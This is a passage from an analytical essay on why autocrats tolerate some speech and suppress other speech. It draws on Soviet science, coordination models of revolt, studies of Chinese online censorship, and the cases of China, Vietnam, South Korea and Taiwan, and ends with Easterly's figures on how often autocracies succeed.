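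The separation is clearer in individual states. Beraja and colleagues mention imperial Germany, which led the world in chemistry without being a democracy. Its professors were largely free to choose what they researched and taught. But in 1898 Prussia passed a law aimed at one physicist, Leo Arons. In 1900 it used the law to remove him from his teaching post because he belonged to the Social Democratic Party. Arons had invented an early mercury-vapour lamp, and the government did not object to his physics.

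The Soviet Union repressed scientists and engineers but still produced excellent physics. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev both did important work in prison design bureaus. In 1949 officials planned a conference to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics as bourgeois ideas but cancelled it, reportedly after the head of the nuclear project warned that the atomic bomb depended on both theories. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August, and Soviet physicists won Nobel Prizes in 1958, 1962 and 1964.

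Biologists had no such protection. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, promised to improve harvests quickly and won Stalin's support. The police arrested his most distinguished opponent, the plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and Vavilov died in prison in 1943. In 1948 Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his views, and universities stopped teaching genetics. The field recovered only after Lysenko lost his influence in the mid-1960s.

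Stalin had good reason to want better harvests, but this didn't protect the geneticists because he couldn't tell whether they or Lysenko were right. Physicists could prove their worth with a single bomb test, but a new method of growing wheat takes years to judge, the weather confuses the results, and officials who had praised Lysenko had reason to report good harvests. Geneticists could have explained the mistake, but by then disagreeing with Lysenko meant disagreeing with the party. If a ruler protects only the research he believes is useful, he will therefore give the least protection to research on the questions he is most wrong about.

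The evidence suggests that most of the measurable economic benefit of free inquiry comes from technical inquiry and a few related liberties. Researchers need to choose their problems, read foreign work and publish what they find. They also need to be free to contradict colleagues who have powerful friends, which is already a kind of criticism of officials. Commercial information probably matters too, since somebody has to learn that a discovery will sell, but these studies don't measure it separately. There is little evidence that the freedom to challenge the ruler himself adds much to output, and nobody has measured what moral inquiry adds.

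The liberties that researchers need can still be dangerous to a ruler. Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and the state rewarded him with honours and unusual freedom. In 1964 he spoke out in the Academy of Sciences against electing one of Lysenko's allies, which was still a dispute about biology. Four years later he wrote an essay calling for intellectual freedom throughout Soviet society, and the authorities barred him from secret work.

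## Why dissent threatens a ruler more than trade does

A ruler falls when enough people act against him at the same time, and each of them has good reason to wait for the others. Disagreement alone does not bring him down, even when most of his subjects share it. An essay by one physicist, Sakharov, could not by itself topple the Soviet state, which had an army of millions.

### Revolt as a coordination problem

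Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, and 600 of them want the ruler gone. The police can jail a crowd of up to 400 but would have to give way to a larger one, so each of the 600 will march only if she expects at least 400 others to join her. At first, each knows only what a few friends think and guesses that 200 people share her view, so nobody marches, and the ruler looks popular even to people who hate him.

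Suppose somebody sends a private letter with the true figure to every house. All 600 now know that a march could succeed, but none knows who else got a letter. If each thinks only half of the others did, she expects at most 300 marchers and stays home.

A newspaper that prints the figure on its front page changes this, because readers know that everyone else has read it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each of the 600 can now expect up to 599 others to join. They might still all stay at home, each fearing that the rest will. They also need a date, because if they came out on six different afternoons, the ruler could jail each group in turn. If the newspaper also prints "Saturday at noon", the ruler is in serious trouble, even though nobody's opinion of him has changed.

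A merchant can usually act on commercial information by himself. If he learns that wheat sells for more in the next port, he can ship some there, and he makes more money if nobody else has heard. But a discontented person gains little from knowing how many others are discontented until they know it too.

People also differ in courage. In a factory of ten workers, the boldest might protest alone, the next might join once one person is protesting, the next once two are, and so on up to the most timid, who waits for nine. If the boldest walks out, the other nine follow. But if the second worker waited for two protesters instead of one, the protest would stop at one person, even though the workers would be about as angry. The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds like these to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everybody, including the people who make them.

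Around 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, East Germany, on 9 October 1989, and the security forces did not shoot. Within a month the crowds grew to several hundred thousand. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann argued that people who had stayed home could judge from the size of each march how many others were discontented. The factory protest, too, would have ended with one person if the second worker had never heard about the first. A ruler therefore has reason to suppress news of a protest even when the news is hostile to the protesters.

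### Goods that help opponents organise

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs (2005) asked which public goods make this kind of coordination easier. In the Hoover Institution's *Richer but Not Freer*, they write that economic growth helps an autocrat in the short run by bringing in taxes and pleasing his subjects. Later, they argue, it threatens him by making office more valuable to his rivals and giving more people the time, education and money to take part in politics.

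His way out, they argue, is to ration what they call coordination goods, which help opponents organise but add comparatively little to growth. They list four:

- political rights, including free speech and the rights to organise and to demonstrate peacefully
- wider human rights, such as freedom from arbitrary arrest, physical abuse and discrimination, and the right to travel
- a diverse and largely unregulated press
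- accessible higher education, which trains possible opposition leaders.

Roads, health care, primary schools and national defence are not coordination goods. Fidel Castro risked nothing politically by improving Cuban health care, and the North Korean government could safely teach nearly everyone to read. Coordination goods are not especially expensive, and some cost more to suppress than to allow, since a government that jams foreign radio also has to produce its own propaganda.

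Bueno de Mesquita and Downs tested the argument on about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999. Press freedom and civil liberties, which are coordination goods, reduced an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20%. Other public goods either made no difference to survival or improved it, and autocrats suppressed them much less consistently than coordination goods. Except at the highest levels of income per head, countries could grow substantially while suppressing coordination goods. Regimes that combined growth with this suppression became safer for at least the next five to ten years.

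The survival figure is far larger than anything in the speech model. At that figure, a ruler's risk of losing power within a year would rise from 2% to about 20%. The patient ruler would then need four to five times as much output to make free speech worthwhile, compared with 60% more under the invented figures.

Part of this gap probably comes from reverse causation. When a ruler is losing power, editors grow bolder because they expect him to be gone soon, so a free press can be a result of his weakness. The period also includes the end of communism in Eastern Europe, when press controls and governments collapsed within months of each other. Frightened rulers also tend to censor more, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction by making censorship look more dangerous than it is. But even if only a quarter of the estimated effect is real, press freedom and civil liberties add four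 or five points to the ruler's hazard, more than the three points in the example.

### Are universities on the wrong list?

Higher education is the weakest item on the list, because China and Singapore both expanded it, though neither government was trying to help its opponents. China took in about one million new students in 1998 and about six million ten years later. Singapore's public universities admitted roughly a quarter of each age group around 2010 and about 40% by 2020.

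Universities don't fit the definition well, because they add a good deal to output as well as training possible rebels. A government that wants engineers has to bring thousands of young people together and teach them to argue, but it can still try to stop them organising. After students led the protests in Tiananmen Square, China made Peking University's new students spend a year in military training before starting their courses. From 1964 until the late 1970s, Singapore required university applicants to have a government certificate stating that they were not a security risk. Both governments seem to have concluded that the danger came from independent student politics, which they could restrict while expanding universities.

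Some of the wider human rights also fit the definition poorly. Merchants need to travel, and few foreign managers will move to a country where the police might arrest them for no reason. A ruler can offer these protections to people who do business and withhold them from people who hold meetings, much as the courts in Nazi Germany, as Fraenkel described them, separated commercial cases from political ones. Press freedom and the right to organise fit the definition better, because they are harder to grant to engineers without also granting them to the opposition, and an economy seems able to grow for a long time without them.

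The exception for the richest countries may reflect how little foreign technology they have left to copy. But few autocracies without oil were rich between 1970 and 1999, so this part of the result probably depends on a handful of cases.

### What Chinese censors removed

Cross-country figures can't show which words a government fears. King and colleagues came closer to showing this by collecting Chinese social media posts before the censors had read them. Their software downloaded posts from 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011 and then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online video game. The main sample contained 3,674,698 posts, and the researchers randomly selected 127,283 of them for closer analysis.

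They compared two explanations. If the censors wanted to protect the government's image, they should have removed criticism. If they wanted to prevent collective action, meaning people acting together without the government's direction, they should have removed posts about protests and similar events, whichever side the writer took.

The censors removed about 13% of all posts, mostly within a day. A topic's political sensitivity predicted surprisingly little. They removed 24% of posts on the topics the researchers had expected to be most sensitive and 16% on the least sensitive. Timing mattered much more. The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each. During bursts about events that might lead to collective action, the share of posts removed was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. It was 1 point lower during bursts about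 government policy and 4 points lower during bursts about other news.

The censors removed about 80% of posts about Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in Fuzhou by a man angry about the demolition of housing, whether the posts criticised the government or supported it. They deleted one post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised official efforts to compensate people who lost their homes. They removed only about 10% of posts about the one-child policy, corruption and food prices, whether critical or supportive. They left up a post that blamed Mao for China's lack of accountability and called the party's talk of internal democracy an excuse for one-party rule.

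The censors also removed posts about a rush to buy salt. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a false rumour spread through Zhejiang province that the iodine in salt protected people from radiation. This was commercial information, but it drew crowds into shops without any direction from the government. So speech about goods can also worry a ruler when it makes many people do the same thing at once.

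The main exception to the pattern was criticism of the censors themselves, which they removed all the time. This is hard to justify as a way of preventing riots and looks more like officials using their power for their own benefit.

These results cover only posts that stayed online long enough for the software to find them. They leave out posts that people were too frightened to write and posts that automatic filters blocked before publication. King and colleagues thought physical violence, threats and the self-censorship they cause were probably the most important omissions.

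### The posting experiment

In *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) tested what the filters did by writing their own posts. They opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese sites, including the three largest microblogging services, and submitted 1,200 different posts in three rounds between April and July 2013.

The researchers submitted two posts from each account, one about a collective-action event and one about an unrelated policy or news story. One of the two, chosen at random, supported the government, and the other criticised it. The four main collective-action events were the funeral of a Tibetan woman who had set herself on fire, a village protest over land for a golf course, a deadly clash in Xinjiang, and the release of Ai Weiwei's album about his imprisonment.

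Writing about one of these events raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether the post supported or criticised the government made no clear difference.

Filters on 66 of the 100 sites held at least some posts for review, and 63% of the held posts never appeared. But the keyword filters were clumsy and caught posts praising the government's fight against corruption because those posts contained the word "corruption". Human censors made the decisions that produced the overall pattern. The researchers also set up their own social media site inside China, and the company that supplied the software advised them to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

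King and colleagues then looked for the limits of the rule. The censors paid no special attention to a protest that took place only online, or to the annual march in Hong Kong, which was unlikely to spread to the mainland. In December 2013 President Xi Jinping queued for steamed buns in a Beijing restaurant, and the visit prompted many posts about corruption, house prices and the lack of elections. The censors removed 18% of the posts that criticised him and 14% of those that supported him, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some blog posts calling for multiparty competition also stayed online that year.

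This is more political dissent than most people would expect a one-party state to permit. The censors seem to have worried less about someone who denied the party's right to rule than about a villager who reported that his neighbours were marching, which suggests treating criticism of the party and reports of collective action as separate kinds of dissent.

### Was criticism really free?

After reanalysing the data and studying the government's instructions to censors, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) argued for a more cautious version of that conclusion in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*. They pointed out that many of the posts in the original sample appeared while the government was asking the public to comment on its proposals. A farmer who attacks a draft rule on land after a ministry has invited comments is doing what the government asked, so his post's survival reveals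 little about how censors would treat the same attack if nobody had invited it. The experiment doesn't remove this problem, because it randomised whether a post was critical but not whether the government had asked for criticism.

The definition of a collective-action event is also broad. It includes news about anyone who has organised people in the past, so an album of songs by Ai Weiwei counted. But he is one of the government's best-known critics as well, so censors could have deleted posts about him because of his organising or his criticism.

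Censors may care more about the aim of a criticism than these studies allowed for. Shao's *Dilemma of Criticism* (2018), a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals, suggests that censors tend to block challenges to the party's leading role and tolerate complaints about its performance. This is close to the distinction between political dissent and criticism of officials. The sample is small, and survey answers may differ from what censors do at work.

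Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, used leaked documents from a social media company to study which users it reported to the government. They found that the state often cared more about who was speaking than about what they said. They also found that the state tried to win over, restrain or punish influential people outside the party. Companies often did not report a discussion of a strike until it had spread widely, but they did report widely shared ridicule of top leaders.

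This contradicts the narrow rule about protests but fits the broader idea of coordination quite well. A blogger with ten million readers can coordinate people across a country, as the front page did in the town, because each reader knows that millions of others have seen the same post. He could announce a march even if he has only written about house prices so far, and a ruler who waits until he does may act too late.

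China has also tightened its limits since the original data were collected. In 2013 the authorities arrested or publicly shamed several popular bloggers. That September, China's highest court ruled that people could go to prison for a false and defamatory post if 5,000 people viewed it or 500 shared it. China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News* describes a decline in discussion of sensitive topics on the large microblogging site Weibo and reports an analysis of the site's internal censorship orders from 2011 to 2014.

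In 2020 the retired property developer Ren Zhiqiang wrote an essay about the government's handling of Covid-19 that called an unnamed leader a clown. He did not call for a protest. That September, a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for corruption. The charge may have had some substance, but few observers thought the timing was a coincidence. Ren once had tens of millions of followers online, so his case fits Gallagher and Miller's account better than a rule that spares all criticism.

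Around 2011 to 2013, Chinese censors probably treated news of collective action much more harshly than ordinary criticism. It is less certain how much unwelcome criticism they tolerated even then, and they have since become less tolerant of it.

### The danger of looking incompetent

Guriev and Treisman offer a reason for a ruler to fear criticism even if nobody is organising protests. In their model, which deliberately leaves out how protesters coordinate, the public overthrows a dictator it believes to be incompetent. An educated elite can tell whether he is, but everyone else has to judge from their living standards, official propaganda and what the elite says in independent media.

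A numerical example shows how a single article can matter. Suppose that half of all dictators are competent, and that the economy does well in 80% of years under a competent dictator and 40% under an incompetent one. After a good year, citizens put the chance that their ruler is competent at 67%, and after a bad year at 25%. Then a newspaper publishes a damaging story that is twice as likely to appear under an incompetent ruler. The estimate falls to 50% after the good year and to 14% after the bad one. If citizens revolt when their estimate drops below 20%, the ruler can ignore the story in a good year but has to stop it in a bad one.

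A ruler can pay to contain dissent by making better propaganda, censoring the press, bribing the elite or equipping the police. Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief in Peru paid television stations bribes of a million dollars or more to slant their coverage. But this spending takes money from public services or raises taxes, and citizens who notice that they are poorer think less of the ruler. In the model, a dictator who can keep the elite quiet with bribes lasts longer than one who censors it. Dictators in the model use serious violence only when everything else has failed, so the public sees violence as a sign of incompetence and dictators have a reason to hide it.

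Guriev and Treisman's theory predicts that rulers spend more on censorship and propaganda when the economy weakens. They point to Turkey, where growth fell from 7.8% in 2010 to 0.8% in 2012 while the number of journalists in prison rose from 4 to 49. Many of these were Kurdish journalists whom prosecutors accused of supporting terrorism, so the slump may not be the main cause. Guriev and Treisman also note that censorship in China increased after growth slowed, but a new leader had taken over at about the same time.

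### What each theory predicts a ruler will permit

Neither theory set out to cover all five kinds of speech, but each has implications for them.

| Kind of speech | If the danger is coordination | If the danger is looking incompetent |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial information | Permit, unless it draws crowds | Permit, except bad news about the economy |
| Technical inquiry | Permit, but control student and professional groups | Permit, except findings that expose failed policies |
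| Criticism of officials | Permit, unless it concerns a protest | Permit if people blame the officials and not the ruler |
| Political dissent | Permit isolated critics, but suppress parties, marches and critics with large followings | Suppress convincing attacks on the ruler's record, even by isolated critics |
| Moral inquiry | Permit essays, but suppress independent churches and movements | Permit, unless it casts doubt on the ruler's competence |

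The theories differ most clearly on two cases, a post that supports the government during a riot and an economist with few readers who shows that the official growth figures are false. A ruler who fears coordination deletes the post and leaves the economist alone, while one who fears for his reputation leaves the post up and silences the economist. The Chinese censors' treatment of the Fuzhou post supports the coordination theory, but China's arrests of people who reported bad economic news support the reputation theory.

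Real rulers probably face both dangers, and protection against one partly makes up for weakness against the other. In the town of 1,000, a ruler whose good record has reduced his opponents from 600 to 300 has no reason to fear the front page, since even a perfectly organised march would be too small. If a recession brings the number back to 600, he must either restore his reputation or stop people from finding each other. He then has a reason to suppress both criticism and organisation, and may ban much that he had safely allowed for years.

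Moral inquiry fits badly into either theory. Guriev and Treisman assume that everyone wants a competent ruler, and in the town example, 600 people are already assumed to want their ruler gone. An argument that even a competent ruler has no right to govern without consent could turn some of the other 400 against him, even if his record stayed excellent and nobody marched. That might take decades, so suppressing the argument is less urgent for a ruler than suppressing a call to meet on Saturday. But a ruling party that expects to govern for a century has more reason to worry about the argument than a dictator who expects to last five years.

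## States that opened markets and kept control of speech

In the speech model, both the patient and the impatient ruler did best by freeing their engineers and silencing everyone else. According to the Hoover Institution article, repressive governments in much of Asia and Africa until the 1980s restricted goods that their economies needed as well as those their opponents needed, and grew poorer as a result. China, Vietnam, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are the best-known states that have since tried to restrict only what helps opponents.

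### Six countries on three indexes

The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of Economic Freedom* (2026) scores countries from 0 to 100. Heritage, an American think tank that campaigns for free markets, averages 12 equally weighted scores for the rule of law, the size of government, regulation and open markets. The press ranks below come from the *Rangliste der Pressefreiheit 2026* (2026) by Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which judges the political, legal, economic and social conditions for journalism in each country, and journalists' safety. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives countries up to 40 points for political rights, such as competitive elections, and up to 60 for civil liberties. The two totals together determine whether a country is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

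| Country | Economic freedom | Press freedom rank (of 180) | Political status | Income per head | Yearly growth, 2015–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 84.4 | 123 | Partly Free | $157,000 | 3% |
| UAE | 70–80 | 158 | Not Free | $80,000 | 3% |
| Vietnam | 60–70 | 174 | Not Free | $17,000 | 6% |
| China | 48.3 | 178 | Not Free | $28,000 | 6% |
| Ethiopia | 48.1 | 148 | Not Free | $4,000 | 8% |
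| Zimbabwe | 35.2 | 124 | Not Free | $5,000 | 2% |

The ranges for the UAE and Vietnam are Heritage's 2025 bands. Incomes are adjusted for local prices. The growth rates and all incomes except Singapore's are approximate, and all the income and growth figures depend on what governments report. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official growth with the spread of night-time lights in satellite images and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by about 35%. If that average applied to China, its 6% growth would really be about 4.4%.

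Singapore and Zimbabwe rank next to each other in press freedom, but Singapore has the freest economy in the world by Heritage's measure and Zimbabwe has one of the least free. A controlled press is evidently compatible with either a free or an unfree economy. The press freedom ranking also doesn't always reflect changes in a country's score. Singapore kept its place in 2026 although its score fell from 45.78 to 44.57, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore holds 123rd place in 2026 RSF press freedom index* (2026), because scores fell in many other countries too.

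Heritage classes China's economy as "repressed", barely ahead of Ethiopia's, and scores it 3.7 points lower than in 1995, although the economy has grown roughly tenfold since then. China's average income is also much higher than the $10,316 average for the "repressed" group. Part of the explanation is that the index started in 1995, after many of the most important reforms. The index also lowers China's score for weak courts and state control of banks, however fast the economy grows. China therefore counts as a state that opened its markets only in comparison with its own past.

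The four states also differ a good deal in politics. Freedom House gives Singapore 19 of 40 points for political rights, Vietnam 4 and China minus 2. Scores can be negative because Freedom House deducts points from governments that deliberately change the ethnic make-up of a region. The UAE has different rules for different groups of people as well as for different kinds of speech. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, whom the government can deport, and Dubai has a financial district with its own English-language commercial courts. In 2018 a court in Abu Dhabi sentenced the engineer Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison for criticising the government online.

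### China since 1978

China's leaders separated markets from politics almost from the start of reform. In December 1978 the party under Deng Xiaoping turned to economic development. Over the next few years it let farmers sell what they grew beyond a quota and opened four coastal zones to foreign investors. Also in December 1978, an electrician named Wei Jingsheng put up a poster in Beijing calling for democracy. Deng responded in March 1979 by naming four principles that nobody could question, including the leadership of the party, and a court later sentenced Wei to 15 years in prison.

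China enforced its limits on speech loosely for much of the 1980s. A Shanghai newspaper, the *World Economic Herald*, published economists who wanted faster market reform, and more and more of its writers wanted political reform as well. In April 1989 it prepared an issue in memory of Hu Yaobang, a reformist leader whose death had set off the student protests. The party chief in Shanghai, Jiang Zemin, dismissed the editor, and the paper soon closed. In June the army killed at least several hundred people while clearing the protesters from Beijing.

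Growth fell from about 11% in 1988 to about 4% in each of the next two years, and conservatives in the party wanted to reverse the market reforms as well. Deng toured the south in early 1992 to defend the reforms, and the economy grew by 14% that year. Jiang, who had shut down the economists' newspaper, became the national party leader in 1989. Under him, China adopted much of what the newspaper had argued for, and it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

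The public in China could buy internet access from 1995, and rules issued in 1996 sent all foreign traffic through state-controlled gateways. According to the Hoover Institution article, the government later set up a special internet police force and made Microsoft block words such as "freedom" and "democracy" in its blogging software. Facebook and Twitter have been inaccessible without special software since 2009. Blocking these sites also protected Chinese internet companies from foreign competitors.

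In April 2013, five months after Xi Jinping became party leader, the party secretly ordered officials, in Document No. 9, to resist seven ideas, including press freedom, civil society and dwelling on the party's past mistakes. In July 2015 police detained or questioned more than 200 human rights lawyers and their colleagues. Freedom House notes that Zhang Zhan, who had gone to prison for her 2020 reports from Wuhan, received another four-year sentence in September 2025.

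Control of speech hasn't stopped people in China from protesting. Freedom House counted nearly 1,400 protests and other acts of dissent there in the third quarter of 2025, 45% more than a year earlier. Most Chinese protests are small and concern local grievances such as unpaid wages or unfinished flats. The party seems to have kept them from joining up, which is what a ruler would aim for under the coordination theory.

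### How the Chinese government divides speech

Licensing lets the state block much political reporting before anyone writes it. A private company can run a website, but it needs a licence to publish news, and the state doesn't license private companies to do their own political reporting. The state can therefore let a business website list a factory's prices without also licensing journalists who might ask who owns the factory.

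The government also makes companies responsible for what their users post. In April 2018 it ordered ByteDance, which owns TikTok, to close a popular joke-sharing app. The founder apologised publicly and promised to increase his staff of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Liability makes the companies, rather than the treasury, pay for censorship. It also encourages them to delete too much, since they can lose a whole product by leaving up the wrong post but lose very little by removing a harmless one.

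The filter on foreign websites has exceptions for people who need those sites for work. A multinational can lease a private international line from a state telecoms company if its staff use it only for office purposes. In 2025 the island province of Hainan, a free-trade zone, began to let companies apply for access to blocked foreign sites. Researchers have had less success in getting access. In 2016, 78 Chinese scientists reportedly petitioned Xi to relax the restrictions because they were interfering with research. Some universities have their own ways through the filter, and many academics use virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where traffic is going. The authorities mostly tolerate this, but scientists can lose their access whenever the party is nervous.

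Chatbots posed a new problem because nobody can review their answers in advance. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require them to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine the state. The rules apply only to services for the public in China, so companies and research institutes can use models internally that providers could not legally offer to the public.

A technical standard from February 2024 makes the division unusually precise. A developer has to prepare at least 500 questions that its chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about Chinese politics and history. The chatbot passes if it refuses at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. The limit on needless refusals suggests that the government knows an overcautious chatbot would be useless. But developers choose many of the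 questions themselves, so a high score is weak evidence that a chatbot refuses and answers what the government wants it to.

### How much people want what the filter blocks

A filter with many exceptions seems dangerous for a ruler, because anyone who gets through it to read about chemistry can also read about Tiananmen. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) tested how much this matters in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. Their experiment began in late 2015 with about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities. They randomly chose which students received 18 months of free access to software that bypassed the filter.

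Almost half of the students who received access to foreign news sites never activated it. The rest spent hardly any time on those sites, and access alone had little effect on what students knew or believed.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read blocked news sites by sending them quizzes for four months and paying small amounts for correct answers, which were in foreign news reports. These students began to read the sites and kept reading after the payments ended. By the end of the experiment they knew more about events that the government had censored, trusted the government less and were more pessimistic about the economy. They were also more willing to pay for the software. Students passed some of the news on to their roommates, but too few people were looking for it to inform a whole campus.

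So the students' lack of interest was real, but it could change. They seem to have underestimated how much they would value uncensored news, perhaps because they had grown up without it. The effects on opinion may be larger than the surveys found, since students in Beijing have good reason not to tell a stranger that they distrust the government.

The experiment is mostly good news for a ruler. He can let engineers and exporters through the filter at little risk, because most of them will read technical manuals rather than political news. The danger is that some event will lead them to political news, as the quizzes did. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) studied one such event in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*. When China abruptly blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, many users acquired VPNs to get back onto it. Some then joined Twitter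 and Facebook, where they came across political news they hadn't been looking for.

### Vietnam

Vietnam's Communist Party began market reforms, called doi moi ("renovation"), in 1986, when prices were rising by several hundred per cent a year. Within about three years the country went from importing rice to exporting it. Foreign manufacturers, especially of electronics, have since driven much of its growth, and they have little reason to care about its politics.

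Vietnam leaves Facebook and YouTube open and has never built an internet filter on China's scale. Many small traders sell through the two sites, so a ban would hurt the economy. The government instead makes the companies remove posts and punishes the people who write them. Reuters reported that in early 2020 state telecoms companies took Facebook's local servers offline until it agreed to censor more. Freedom House's *Vietnam*, an assessment of internet freedom, gives the country 12 of 25 points for ease of access, but only 6 of 35 for freedom from limits on content and 4 of 40 for users' rights. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) reports that party-controlled courts still sentence people who argue for free speech online.

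A ruler can therefore control speech without a filter like China's if he is willing to jail people for what they post and the platforms need his market. Vietnam's method probably costs its traders less than China's does, but is probably just as harsh on dissidents.

### Where the division breaks down

Like some other economic facts, an unemployment rate is useful both to companies deciding where to hire and to people judging the government. In June 2023 unemployment among urban Chinese aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3%. The statistics office stopped publishing the figure in August. It resumed in January 2024 with a new method that left out students and gave a rate of 14.9%. There is a reasonable case for leaving out students, but the timing made the change hard to trust. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had stopped publishing hundreds of statistics,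 including figures on land sales and foreign investment.

Investors who can't rely on official figures will hire others to investigate for them, but this has also become risky. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American company that investigates potential business partners for its clients, and detained five of its Chinese staff. The authorities later fined the company about $1.5 million for carrying out surveys without permission.

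Economists have trouble for the same reason. In December 2024 Gao Shanwen, the chief economist of a state-owned brokerage, told an audience in Washington that China's true growth in recent years might have been around 2% rather than the official 5%. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi ordered an investigation and that the authorities barred Gao from speaking in public. It had earlier reported that Zhu Hengpeng, a senior economist at a government research institute, disappeared from public view after criticising Xi's management of the economy in a private chat group. Economists who saw what happened to Gao will be less likely to tell Xi the true growth rate, which he needs to know more than anyone.

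The action against technology companies is harder to judge. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech in Shanghai that accused China's financial regulators of stifling innovation. Ten days later the authorities halted his finance company Ant Group's stock market launch, which would have been the largest in history. In 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, removed the taxi company Didi from app stores days after it listed its shares in New York, and banned private tutoring companies from making a profit on school subjects. Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value.

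Regulators had sound reasons to act against Ant, which arranged huge numbers of loans and left banks with nearly all the risk. Several other governments were also pursuing technology companies for abusing market power. Ma's speech may have affected only the timing of the action. But other businesspeople could not be sure of that, so it was safest for companies of any size to keep quiet about policy. The government has since tried to reassure them, and in February 2025 Ma sat in the front row at a meeting between Xi and leading entrepreneurs.

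Researchers can censor themselves without a state order. *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex, 2020) reports a survey of more than 500 China scholars who worked outside the country. Severe repression was rare. About 9% said that Chinese authorities had called them in for a talk in the previous ten years, and about 5% reported trouble getting a visa. Yet around 70% agreed that self-censorship was a concern in their field. Scholars inside China have more to lose, but no comparable survey of them exists, probably because answering one would be dangerous.

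The best measurements of the harm from censorship come from studies of particular restrictions. The block on Google, which narrowed the range of knowledge that Chinese inventors used, also affected investors. *Internet Searching and Stock Price Crash Risk* (Xu, Xuan and Zheng, 2021) compares Chinese companies that investors had often looked up on Google with companies they had looked up less. After Google withdrew its search service from mainland China in 2010, the risk of a sudden collapse in share price rose by 19% for the companies that investors had looked up more often. Investors had apparently been using Google to find bad news early, and without it the news came out all at once. Estimating lost output from this change in crash risk would take a good deal of guesswork.

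### South Korea and Taiwan

Two other Asian economies grew very fast under governments that jailed their critics, but both later became democracies. In South Korea, Park Chung-Hee took power in a coup in 1961, and in 1975 he made it a crime to criticise the constitution that kept him in office. In late 1974 his intelligence agency pressured companies into pulling their advertisements from the newspaper *Dong-A Ilbo*, and readers bought small notices to keep it alive. The next spring the paper's management dismissed more than 100 journalists.

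The Nationalist Party ruled Taiwan under martial law from 1949 to 1987. It froze the number of newspapers at 31 and limited how many pages they could print, but it let exporters do business.

In January 1987 South Korean police tortured a student to death, and newspapers reported it. Huge protests followed in June. Roh Tae-Woo, a general chosen to succeed Chun Doo-Hwan, Park's successor as military ruler, agreed to a direct presidential election. Taiwan ended martial law that July and lifted its newspaper limits in January 1988. Both economies kept growing at roughly 7–9% a year for the next decade, so free speech brought neither a boom nor a slump. Taiwan now scores 38 out of 40 for political rights (Taiwan News, 2026), and RSF ranks it 28th for press freedom and South Korea 47th. Heritage's index ranks Taiwan's economy as the fifth freest (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

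These cases are the best evidence that states that open markets eventually lose control of speech, because growth produced the students and middle-class families who protested in Seoul. But both countries depended on American protection, and the US government urged Chun not to use the army. Seoul was also about to host the 1988 Olympics. China has no such protector, and it is already richer than either country was in 1987.

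The rulers also had less to fear from elections than the ruler in the speech model does. Roh won the South Korean presidency in December 1987 with about 37% of the vote because two opposition leaders split the rest. The Nationalists kept Taiwan's presidency until 2000. A ruling group that expects to win, or at least to survive, has something like the pension that made free speech attractive to the patient ruler. Chun's later prosecution was less encouraging for other dictators. A court sentenced him to death in 1996 for his coup and the 1980 killing of protesters in Gwangju, though a higher court reduced the sentence and he received a pardon in 1997.

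### Famous successes and ordinary autocrats

China, Singapore and South Korea became famous because they grew, so looking only at them gives a skewed picture of autocracy. In *Benevolent Autocrats*, the economist Easterly (2011) also counted countries whose incomes fell. He defined a big success as a developing country whose income per head grew by more than 4% a year between 1960 and 2008, and a big failure as one where it shrank by more than 0.5% a year.

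| | Big failure | In between | Big success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 10 | 70 | 9 |
| Democracies | 0 | 12 | 1 |

Nine of the ten big successes were autocracies, so a country that succeeded had a 90% chance of being one. But an adviser who is deciding whether to recommend autocracy needs the reverse probability, and only 9 of the 89 autocracies succeeded, or about 10%. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

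P(success | autocracy) = P(autocracy | success) × P(success) / P(autocracy) = 0.90 × 0.098 / 0.873 ≈ 0.10

About 10% of all countries succeeded, so knowing that a country is an autocracy tells us almost nothing about its chance of success. People forget the failed autocracies partly because they hear less about them. Between 1960 and 2008, the *New York Times* ran about 42,000 articles on the average successful autocracy and 5,700 on the average failed one.

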